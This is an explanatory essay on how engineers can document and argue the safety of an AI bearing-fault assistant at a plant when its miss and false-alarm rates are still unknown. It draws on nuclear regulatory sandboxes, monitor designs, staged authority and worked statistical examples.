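The rule matters because other people will use the entry in calculations. Suppose a site has four serious bearing faults a year, and a risk engineer multiplies this by the assistant's miss rate. If the cell is blank and the spreadsheet treats it as zero, the assistant appears to miss no faults. If the cell holds the design target of 15%, the result is 0.6 missed faults a year, which looks like a forecast but only restates the target. The true figure could be anything from zero to four. An entry of "low"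 is no better, because each reader will substitute their own number.

An unmeasured miss rate is not evidence that an assistant is poor. Mukundan and colleagues similarly insist that uncertainty about a person must not count as proof of something bad about them. Engineers may assume the worst in their safety argument, but they should label that as an assumption.

Mukundan and colleagues advise asking whether an action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. The plant could justify running a trial whether the assistant misses none of the four faults or all of them. It couldn't justify cutting its weekly inspections if the assistant misses all four, so it needs to know the miss rate before making that decision.

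### Why consequences need their own entry

Engineers can often work out what a missed fault would do to the plant long before they know how often the assistant will miss one. Adelard's route map uses this by rating an AI system on how much its failures would affect safety and whether anyone would notice them.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
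| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard left failure frequency out because it may be hard to determine for AI. For example, it may be very difficult to estimate how likely a model is to fail on data unlike its training data. Adelard treats a failure as undetectable if people would probably not notice it until it affected other parts of the plant. It also warns against assuming that an operator will step in.

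The route map rates the system as a whole, but the plant assistant's two types of error belong in different rows. A technician soon discovers a false alarm, while a miss may go unnoticed until the pump starts to fail. If the pump has a minor effect on safety, a false alarm rates "low" and a miss rates "medium". Staff who haven't finished the plant's hazard analysis may not know which column applies, in which case that entry should be "unknown" too.

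A study of colon biopsies shows how much the consequences of an error can vary at the same error rate. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of IGUANA, a program that sorts biopsy slides into normal and abnormal. Its developers intend it to report normal slides without a pathologist, which would go beyond decision support. On 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, it missed 10.4% of the abnormal slides (220).

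The misses affected 164 patients. For 129 of them, doctors could review all the relevant biopsies and judge what harm the misses would have caused.

| Harm | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 114 | 88.4% |
| **Minimal** | 10 | 7.8% |
| **Minor** | 3 | 2.3% |
| **Moderate** | 1 | 0.8% |
| **Major** | 1 | 0.8% |

The most common reason a miss was harmless was that another biopsy from the same patient revealed the problem. Nearly as often, the missed growth was a low-risk polyp that doctors had already removed.

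Evans and colleagues then estimated how many of the missed slides would have caused harm if each had been the patient's only one. The share was 57%, up from about 15% in the review of whole cases. They consider 57% inflated, which is fair for a hospital that usually takes several biopsies. But a clinic that usually takes one could expect more of the misses to cause harm, even if the program missed the same share of slides.

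They conclude that the program may be more suitable for use than its error rates suggest. This is reasonable, but the share of misses that are harmless can also mislead. At a rate of one major harm per 2,080 patients, about ten would be expected among 20,000. Because that estimate rests on a single case, the true figure could be anywhere from less than one to more than 50. The doctors also couldn't fully assess 35 of the affected patients. A hospital therefore needs to know how often the program misses something, what happens when it does, and how many patients it will screen.

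### A completed description

Suppose the plant assistant's owner has ten sites, each with 40 cooling pumps of the same type and the same sensors. With four serious bearing faults a year at each site, five years of records contain about 200 faults. The owner has kept these records from the supplier. Before any trial, its engineers might describe the assistant like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
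| **Version** | Model 4.1, frozen on 1 September 2026; threshold 0.5; sensor software 2.3 |
| **Intended use** | To point out cooling-pump bearings that will pass their wear limit within 30 days, in addition to weekly inspections |
| **Operating envelope** | Steady running at 40–100% load, usually above 70%, with all sensors working; excludes the first hour after start-up |
| **Who decides** | The shift engineer, who can see the raw readings and switch the assistant off |
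| **Level of autonomy** | Advice |
| **What may change** | Supplier updates, sensor wear, pump loads, maintenance methods |
| **Predictability** | Medium, for vibration engineers in steady running. Basis: 1,000 repeated records gave identical scores, and engineers correctly guessed 150 of 200 outputs, half of which were alerts |

The two errors need separate entries.

| | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
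| **Definition** | A bearing passes its wear limit with no alert in the previous 30 days | The assistant flags a record, but the bearing doesn't pass its limit in the next 30 days |
| **Consequence** | The pump may stop, and the standby pump has to take over | A technician spends an hour on a healthy pump |
| **Detection** | At a weekly inspection, or when the pump fails | When the technician measures the bearing |
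| **Reversal** | Possible until the pump fails | Possible, apart from the lost hour |
| **Rate** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| **Target** | At most 15% of faults | At most 5% of healthy records |
| **Test that will replace the unknown** | The 200 faults from the owner's records | A three-month silent trial, with checks on every flagged pump and a random sample of the others |
| **Entry expires** | 31 March 2027, or when the model, threshold or sensors change | The same |

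The targets have their own row so that nobody mistakes them for results. They are rates, not requirements like "find every worn bearing", because, as Adelard points out, an AI component will fail any absolute requirement. The owner should also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. If the whole 95% confidence interval must be below 15%, the assistant can miss no more than 19 of the 200 faults.

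An "unknown" needs an expiry date because people can get used to it. By 31 March, the owner must have a result or decide again whether to keep using the assistant. Until then, the predictability rating can't substitute for the missing result. Mukundan and colleagues similarly warn against averaging separate judgements into one score, because strong evidence on one point can then hide a serious weakness on another.

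The owner also has to define the intended setting honestly. Treating the ten sites as one setting is reasonable if their pumps, sensors and working conditions match. An owner who widened the setting to "any pump with a vibration sensor" could label almost any result "measured in the intended setting".

Some entries also have to be shown in the control room. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a limit may have little effect if it appears only in technical documents. For example, the assistant's screen could show "not valid during start-up" for the first hour, so that the shift engineer doesn't have to remember the exclusion.

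### A poor entry and its correction

A busy engineer might replace all of this with "high accuracy, low risk".

| Poor entry | Correction |
|---|---|
| "High accuracy" | Both error rates are unknown at these sites. The supplier reports 97% accuracy for model 3.8 (measured elsewhere; share of faulty records not given). |
| "Low risk" | A miss can stop a cooling pump, and operators may not notice the fault beforehand. Nobody has measured how often the assistant misses faults. |

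When faults are rare, an assistant that never raises an alert could score higher than the supplier's 97%. From the corrected entry, the plant manager knows to ask for the share of faulty records, the two error rates and results for model 4.1.

An engineer could copy a "low" risk rating from a respectable source, Adelard's route map, and leave out the warning that comes with it. Another table in the route map rates risk by autonomy alone and puts advice to operators at "low". But Adelard adds that this isn't an absolute level of risk, and that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision.

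### Whether "safe" means known or believed

Engineers who call a system "acceptably safe" could mean that they know it is or that they have good reason to believe it is. Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that a safety claim is a claim to knowledge if a proper safety case supports it, but that this knowledge is fallible.

Kaas and Habli start from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can meet this definition by luck. Suppose a plant's engineers believe a test report that gives a miss rate of 8%. The report is about an older model, which they don't realize, but the installed model happens to miss 8% too. Their belief is true and justified, yet they don't know the miss rate. Kaas and Habli therefore add that the justification must come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.

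By this standard, nobody knows an unvalidated assistant's miss rate, even if someone guesses it correctly. After a good trial, engineers could know that the rate is below 15% and still turn out to be wrong. Kaas and Habli call such knowledge fallible. They argue that certainty about AI is impossible because its behaviour is uncertain and its inner workings are hard to interpret. New facts can also defeat a safety claim. In their example, software that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator may be acceptably safe in one hospital, but moving it to another or giving it to untrained staff may undermine that claim.

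This account is hard to apply because a false belief can't be knowledge, and engineers can check whether a claim is true only through their evidence. If the assistant later proves dangerous, its engineers never knew that it was safe, although their safety case may have looked just as good as one for a safe assistant. It can also be unclear which process has to be reliable, since reading test results may be a good way to form true beliefs even though reading results selected by a supplier may not be. Writing "we know" therefore gives readers nothing extra to check. They need the evidence, the conditions it covers and the events that would overturn the claim.

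Kaas and Habli also separate facts from value judgements. Whether an elevator cable can hold 100 times its load is a fact, but whether it ought to hold 1,000 times is a judgement about what is safe enough. In the plant, "the assistant missed 12 of 200 faults" is a finding, and "15% is acceptable" is a decision that someone has to defend. "Acceptably safe" combines the two, so engineers should state the finding and the decision in separate sentences and name the person who set the limit.

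Short phrases in a safety case need the same care. "The scores were identical on 1,000 repeated records" describes a result the engineers checked. "We expect the assistant to miss about 15% of faults" is an estimate and should include the reasons for it. A safety case should avoid the phrase "no known misses", because it is true of every assistant on the day it is installed.

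## What a safety case can argue while error rates are unknown

The plant assistant's record lists both of its error rates as unknown. If its owner wants operators to start using it before the rates are known, the safety case needs an argument that holds whatever they are. Engineers can argue that the existing protections are enough without the assistant, that other equipment limits the harm the assistant can do, that it will be given more authority only as evidence becomes available, or that it is no worse than current practice.

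All four depend heavily on the system around the assistant. Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to build enough confidence in an AI component itself, so it expects any justification to mainly concern the wider system.

### Giving the assistant no credit

Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to a component. If a safety case gives an assistant no credit, it can argue that the plant was safe enough before the assistant was added and that all the existing safeguards are still in place.

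Suppose a site has four serious bearing faults a year and its operators miss 10% of them, or 0.4 a year on average, which the existing safety case accepts. The new safety case keeps that figure even if the supplier promises a lower one, and the figure is still correct if the assistant misses every fault.

Engineers mostly need evidence about the plant, namely the existing safety case for the pumps, procedures that keep the inspections as they are, and records showing that staff still carry them out. They also have to show that the assistant can't interfere with anything else, for example by slowing the network that carries ordinary alarms. Adelard asks for a very careful demonstration of this independence, because software with no control over equipment can still affect safety through the people who read its advice.

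UK nuclear operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a plant's operator has to justify using the assistant as well as show that it is harmless. Adelard points out that a random number generator could also produce only safe outputs. For a first trial, the data the trial will produce may be sufficient justification.

The argument fails if people relax the other protections. A manager might cut weekly inspections to monthly ones, or an engineer might look less closely at pumps without an alert. In the earlier break-even example, looking less closely raised the joint miss rate from 10% to 16.4% without any change to the written procedures. Skills can also fade over several years, and ONR expects safety cases to consider this.

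A safety case can easily end up giving software credit, as one of the two proposals in ONR's 2026 sandbox shows. (In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a possible use of a technology before anyone applies to deploy it.) Software would do the first reading of weld radiographs, which a person does now. A radiographer would then review every film in which the software found an unacceptable defect, but only a sample of those it had cleared. This saves time because no person reads the remaining films, so the safety case has to give the software credit for reading them.

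The developers therefore need to measure the miss rate. Their target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of unacceptable defects with 95% confidence. By the zero-miss formula, the software could meet this target by catching 29 defects out of 29. The developers left normal images out of the training and test sets, so their tests give little idea of how often the software would flag a sound weld.

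Re-reading a sample of the cleared films would help estimate the software's miss rate, but it would leave most of the missed defects in the plant. If the radiographer re-read one cleared film in ten and spotted 90% of the defects in those films, the sample would catch only about 9% of the software's misses.

### Monitors and rules that limit the harm

Engineers can also accept that the assistant will sometimes be wrong and argue that an independent safeguard will stop the error from causing an accident. In the plant, the safeguard could be a conventional alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit, or a switch that stops a pump when its bearing overheats.

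Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor for AI systems. The plant examples here are fictional.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example in the plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment** | Whether inputs are in the operating envelope | Hides alerts during start-up or when a sensor fails | Unfamiliar data can be hard to recognise |
| **Health** | Signs of uncertainty inside the model | Shows a warning when the model is unsure | It usually depends on the model it is checking |
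| **Behaviour** | Whether outputs stay within safe limits | Suspends the assistant if it flags most of the pumps | A wrong output can look perfectly normal |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar data. A simple monitor can keep an error within bounds, but plants use AI where conventional software can't work out the right answer, so the monitor usually can't determine whether the assistant should have raised an alert about a particular pump.

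The monitor needs reliability evidence of its own. Suppose the vibration alarm misses 30% of bearing faults and the assistant misses 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 3% of faults. But both may tend to miss faint faults, and the overlap could then be as high as 10%. Until someone measures the assistant's miss rate, the plant can defend only the claim that the two together miss no more than the alarm's own 30%, provided that operators still respond to the alarm.

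The UK's first nuclear AI sandbox led to a similar rule. ONR and the Environment Agency reported its findings in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, which ONR released in November 2023. Where an AI component's failure could have significant consequences, the report recommends setting the component's probability of failure to 1, so that the other protections have to be good enough by themselves. The report treats this as a cautious assumption until better methods exist, not as a prediction that the AI will always fail.

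A monitor also has to cover the right kind of error. In the other proposal in ONR's 2026 sandbox, software uses a camera to find particular items in nuclear waste, and a separate gamma detector then verifies the radioactivity of the items it identifies. The software currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to find. The manual process has no recorded case of waste going to the wrong category, and the developers want to maintain that record. If the detector measures only the items that the software identifies, it can catch wrong identifications but not the roughly 20% of items that the software misses. A detector that measured everything on the line could catch both.

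Some engineers would use several AI models and take the majority answer, an option the 2023 report lists. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer will be right about 90% of the time, but the gain disappears if they all fail on the same pumps.

Finally, there must be a fallback for when a monitor detects a problem. The 2023 report recommends that the system put itself in a safe state and give the operator enough time to make an informed decision. For the plant assistant, the safe state is off, with the plant relying on inspections instead. This works only if the plant still has people who inspect pumps regularly and know what to look for.

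### Widening authority in stages

A plant can give the assistant very little authority at first and increase it as results come in. At each stage, the plant argues that the harm the assistant could do is acceptable given what people know so far.

The software considered in the 2023 sandbox looks for structural defects. It would first recommend places to inspect and might later also decide which places inspectors could skip. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest starting with equipment that has no safety significance. They list the software's authority, the equipment's safety significance and whether the software keeps learning as separate sources of risk. A plant would be wise to change only one of these at a time, because otherwise it can't tell which change caused a problem.

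ONR's 2026 report describes how a trial or early operation could supply the missing error rates. Operators would start with strict controls, assess how often the software raises false alarms and misses things, and later remove controls that prove unnecessarily burdensome. The report adds that companies may need to design systems and facilities flexible enough to allow these changes. It doesn't specify which results should stop a trial or restore a control, so operators have to write those rules themselves.

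For the plant assistant, they might look like this.

| Stage | What changes | Evidence needed first | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra checks** | An alert prompts a measurement | A completed silent trial | Too many alerts to check, or less careful inspections |
| **Earlier repairs** | An alert can bring an overhaul forward | A false-positive rate below 5% | Technicians repeatedly find healthy bearings |
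| **Fewer inspections** | Pumps without alerts get an inspection every two weeks | At most 19 misses in 200 faults, and a joint miss rate no higher than today's | The joint miss rate rises, or the supplier changes the model |

The plant needs different evidence at different stages. A low false-positive rate can justify bringing repairs forward, because that change mainly makes false alarms more expensive. It can't justify cutting inspections, because that makes misses more dangerous.

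The plant has to set these rules before it sees the results. Suppose the assistant misses 15% of faults, and a manager will widen its authority once it catches 20 faults in a row. If the manager names the 20 faults beforehand, the assistant has about a 4% chance of passing. If the manager accepts any run of 20 catches among the next 200 faults, the chance is about 71%, and once such a run occurs the manager could truthfully report that the assistant "caught its last 20 faults".

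Time without an accident is also poor evidence. At a site with four serious bearing faults a year, three months of use will include one fault on average, and quite possibly none. A rule such as "widen its authority after three quiet months" would probably give a useless assistant more authority.

Evidence from one stage may not apply to the next, because the plant changes too. Once operators stop weekly inspections, for instance, bearings may be in a worse state than any in the assistant's training data. The 2023 report recommends assuming that existing training data is inadequate when an AI system moves to a new phase of operation, unless somebody shows otherwise.

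### Comparing the assistant with current practice

When nobody can establish the right answers, engineers may compare the software with whatever it would replace. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as inferring safety from the claim that a system is "no worse than baseline". Its case study is government software that evaluates companies' bids for contracts. No laboratory test can show which bid deserved to pass, so agreement among reviewers has to serve as the measure of correctness.

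Suppose the software and human reviewers disagree on whether 2.8% of tenders should pass, and the limit is 5%. The number of tenders determines whether this is convincing evidence that the true rate is within the limit. If they disagree on seven tenders out of 250, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 5.7%, so the true rate could be over the limit. If they disagree on 14 out of 500, the interval extends only to about 4.6%, which is below the limit.

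Even a convincing pass would be weak evidence of correctness. If the reviewers are wrong about 10% of tenders, the software's own error rate could be from 7.2% to 12.8%. Agreement therefore supports the claim that the software is not much worse than the reviewers, but it can't show that either is good. If the reviewers undervalue small companies and the software learned from their past decisions, it may make the same mistakes, and the test would count these as agreement.

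The same test would be nearly useless for rare faults, because an assistant that never raised an alert could easily pass it. A plant would have to compare the assistant with its inspectors on faulty pumps and healthy pumps separately.

In the 2023 sandbox, human inspectors had about a 90% probability of detecting structural defects. If new software is exactly as good, its developers would need to test it on about 565 defects, and the inspectors on another 565, to have an 80% chance of showing that the software is at most five percentage points worse. They would probably need fewer if the software and the inspectors examined the same defects.

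Lee and colleagues also want the comparison to be fair and cover the same work. They note that many of the people and older systems used as baselines were never formally certified. A plant can't make this argument until it has error rates for both its assistant and its inspectors.

An argument from similarity requires less data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a new diagnostic tool that shares its model design and data checks with one that hospitals have used safely for two years. They warn that the analogy weakens as the systems or their settings become less alike. The four hospital systems that used Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different thresholds for the same product, so similarity can support running a trial but is a weak reason to skip one.

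### What regulators and industry concluded

The regulators and companies in the 2023 sandbox tested these ideas on a mock safety case that Adelard wrote. Its top claim was that a system containing AI is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. To support this, engineers would have to show that they had adequately defined the requirements, that meeting them would make the system acceptable, and that the system meets them at the start and will continue to do so.

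One group asked whether the safety case for a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox could include a figure for the reliability of its AI component. They concluded that this wasn't possible at present and that such numbers could "drive the wrong behaviours". Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had also failed.

This is compatible with ONR's 2026 suggestion that operators measure false alarms and misses during trials. A trial estimates how often one version of the assistant makes mistakes on one kind of case, while a reliability figure for a safety component has to hold in every condition the component might meet, including rare ones that nobody tested. Even if engineers knew that the assistant missed 12 of 200 bearing faults, they could not justify using 6% in a reactor's risk calculation.

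The 2026 sandbox found no fundamental reason why the two proposals would be incompatible with existing UK regulation. This is much weaker than approval, because ONR says that whether they meet safety requirements will depend on their detailed design, their setting and the assurance built into them. According to ONR's summary, research it commissioned found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that many uses are possible when AI is combined with other technology.

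The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise is the closest to the plant assistant, since it concerned software that detects anomalies in live plant data. About 30 people attended its workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They concluded that software that can explain its outputs helps a safety case but isn't sufficient for uses with high safety implications (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). Such uses still need defence in depth, meaning several separate layers of protection, and representative, well-managed data.

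Nuclear News reports some of the participants' practical suggestions, which include checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, using it only as a second opinion beside conventional analysis, or restricting it to conditions like those in its training data. Participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. That use would reduce the plant's safety margin on the basis of the software's output.

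All three exercises relied more on the surrounding protections than on any figure for the AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ONR led or supported all of them and Adelard contributed to both the 2023 mock case and the research that ONR cites. The exercises used mock or hypothetical safety cases, so none shows that a regulator would accept a real one.

None of the reports is binding, so a plant can borrow ideas from them but can't claim to comply with them. The 2023 and 2026 reports both say that their findings are not formal regulatory positions, and the 2026 report adds that an independent team would assess any real application. The Nuclear Energy Agency doesn't license plants, and its report recommends setting up groups to write guidance. A joint paper on AI principles by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024), likewise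 states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance.

### An argument for the plant assistant's first supervised use

The plant should finish a retrospective test and a silent trial before operators see any alerts. Even then, nobody will have measured how operators behave with the assistant, so the error rates of operators and assistant together will still be unknown. The owner might start with a three-month trial at one site with 40 pumps, and claim that showing the alerts to operators during the trial will not make the pumps less safe than they are now.

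The claim depends on five others.

- **The existing protections are sufficient even if the assistant misses every fault.** The evidence is the current safety case and recent inspection records.
- **Operators will inspect pumps as carefully as before.** A supervisor re-inspects a random sample of pumps each week and compares the results with those from before the trial.
- **False alarms will do little harm.** An alert can prompt a measurement but can't by itself justify stopping a pump. The supervisor suspends the assistant if it raises more than five alerts a day for a week.
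- **The assistant can't affect other equipment.** It receives a copy of the sensor readings and can't send anything back.
- **The supervisor will stop the trial when the rules require it.** The rules name the supervisor and a deputy, and both have practised switching the assistant off.

With one record per pump per day, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about two false alarms a day, each taking a technician an hour. If the assistant flagged every pump, the checks would take 40 hours a day and leave no time for inspections. The limit of five a day therefore protects time for the inspections that the rest of the argument depends on.

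The claim about careful inspections is the weakest. The plant can't test this claim by counting failures, because it expects only one serious fault in three months. Instead, the plant has to watch the inspections, and operators who know about the re-inspections may be more careful than usual.

This argument does not show that the assistant works. If the trial goes well, the owner will learn how operators use the alerts and have a few more known cases. The weekly inspections stay in place until the miss rates justify changing them.

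### How doubts add up

A safety case can look stronger than it is when each of its claims seems nearly certain. One way to check is to estimate the probability that each claim is false and add up those probabilities. The figures for the plant's argument are invented.

| Claim | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Existing protections are sufficient | 2% |
| Operators inspect as carefully as before | 10% |
| False alarms do little harm | 3% |
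| No effect on other equipment | 1% |
| The supervisor stops the trial when required | 4% |
| **Sum of doubts** | **20%** |

The probability that at least one claim is false can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false, which is 20% here. If the conclusion follows whenever all five claims are true, engineers can therefore be at least 80% confident in it, however the doubts are related. If the doubts were independent, the probability that all five claims are true would be 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 81%. Even if they aren't independent, that probability can't exceed 90%, because the claim about inspections is only 90% certain.

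The sum is useful for deciding what to work on. Halving the doubt about inspections would add five percentage points to the guaranteed confidence, while removing all doubt about other equipment would add only one.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates, which are opinions. The sum also leaves out any claim nobody thought to list. If the engineers had forgotten that operators might inspect less carefully, the total doubt would have been 10%, and the argument would have looked stronger.

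The 20% is not the probability of an accident either. If operators inspect less carefully for three months, most likely nothing will happen, because faults are rare and a standby pump is available. Adding doubts can also greatly overstate the probability that the argument fails. With 40 necessary claims and a 3% doubt about each, the sum is 120%, which puts no limit on that probability. And where either of two protections would be enough, the argument fails only if both do, so adding their doubts would make the argument look weaker because it includes a backup.

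The sum is probably best used to compare versions of the same argument. A rule such as "approve anything above 80%" would encourage engineers to lower each estimate of doubt by a point until the argument passes.

### Two objections

A supplier might object that a plant that demands measured error rates before using the assistant will never collect the data needed to measure them. Useful systems would then go unused while preventable faults continued.

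The best reply is that the plant can start a trial without measured error rates and needs them only before it gives the assistant credit. A correct alert can already save a pump during supervised use, so the plant gives up only the savings from cutting inspections. Suppose the owner's ten sites have 40 serious faults a year and currently miss four. In a year without the assistant, they would miss at most four faults that it could have caught. If the owner instead replaced the inspections with an assistant that turned out to miss half the faults, the sites would miss 20.

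This reply is weaker where current protections are poor, because waiting then does more harm. It also doesn't help a product whose only value is replacing a check, such as software that reads weld films so that people don't have to. Its developers have to collect enough defects from several sites or build test pieces with known flaws. Where faults are too rare for either, the software may have to run alongside the existing check indefinitely, and some companies will decide it isn't worth buying on those terms.

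An inspector might object that a safety case without error rates gives false comfort, because busy managers may see its claims, evidence and signatures and take it as proof that the assistant is safe.

A safety case can avoid reassuring anyone about the assistant's accuracy if its claim is narrow enough. The plant's argument assumes that the assistant misses every fault, so anyone who uses that argument in a risk calculation has to enter a miss rate of 100%. Without a written case, the plant would probably still try the assistant, but with no agreed limits and nobody responsible for stopping it.

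The inspector's objection is still partly valid. People remember that a system "has a safety case" long after they have forgotten what the case covered, and an extra check can gradually become the check everyone relies on. An expiry date helps because it makes the owner recheck whether inspections are still as careful as they were. If the owner wants to remove an inspection because of the assistant, the objection is correct, and the plant needs measured error rates first.
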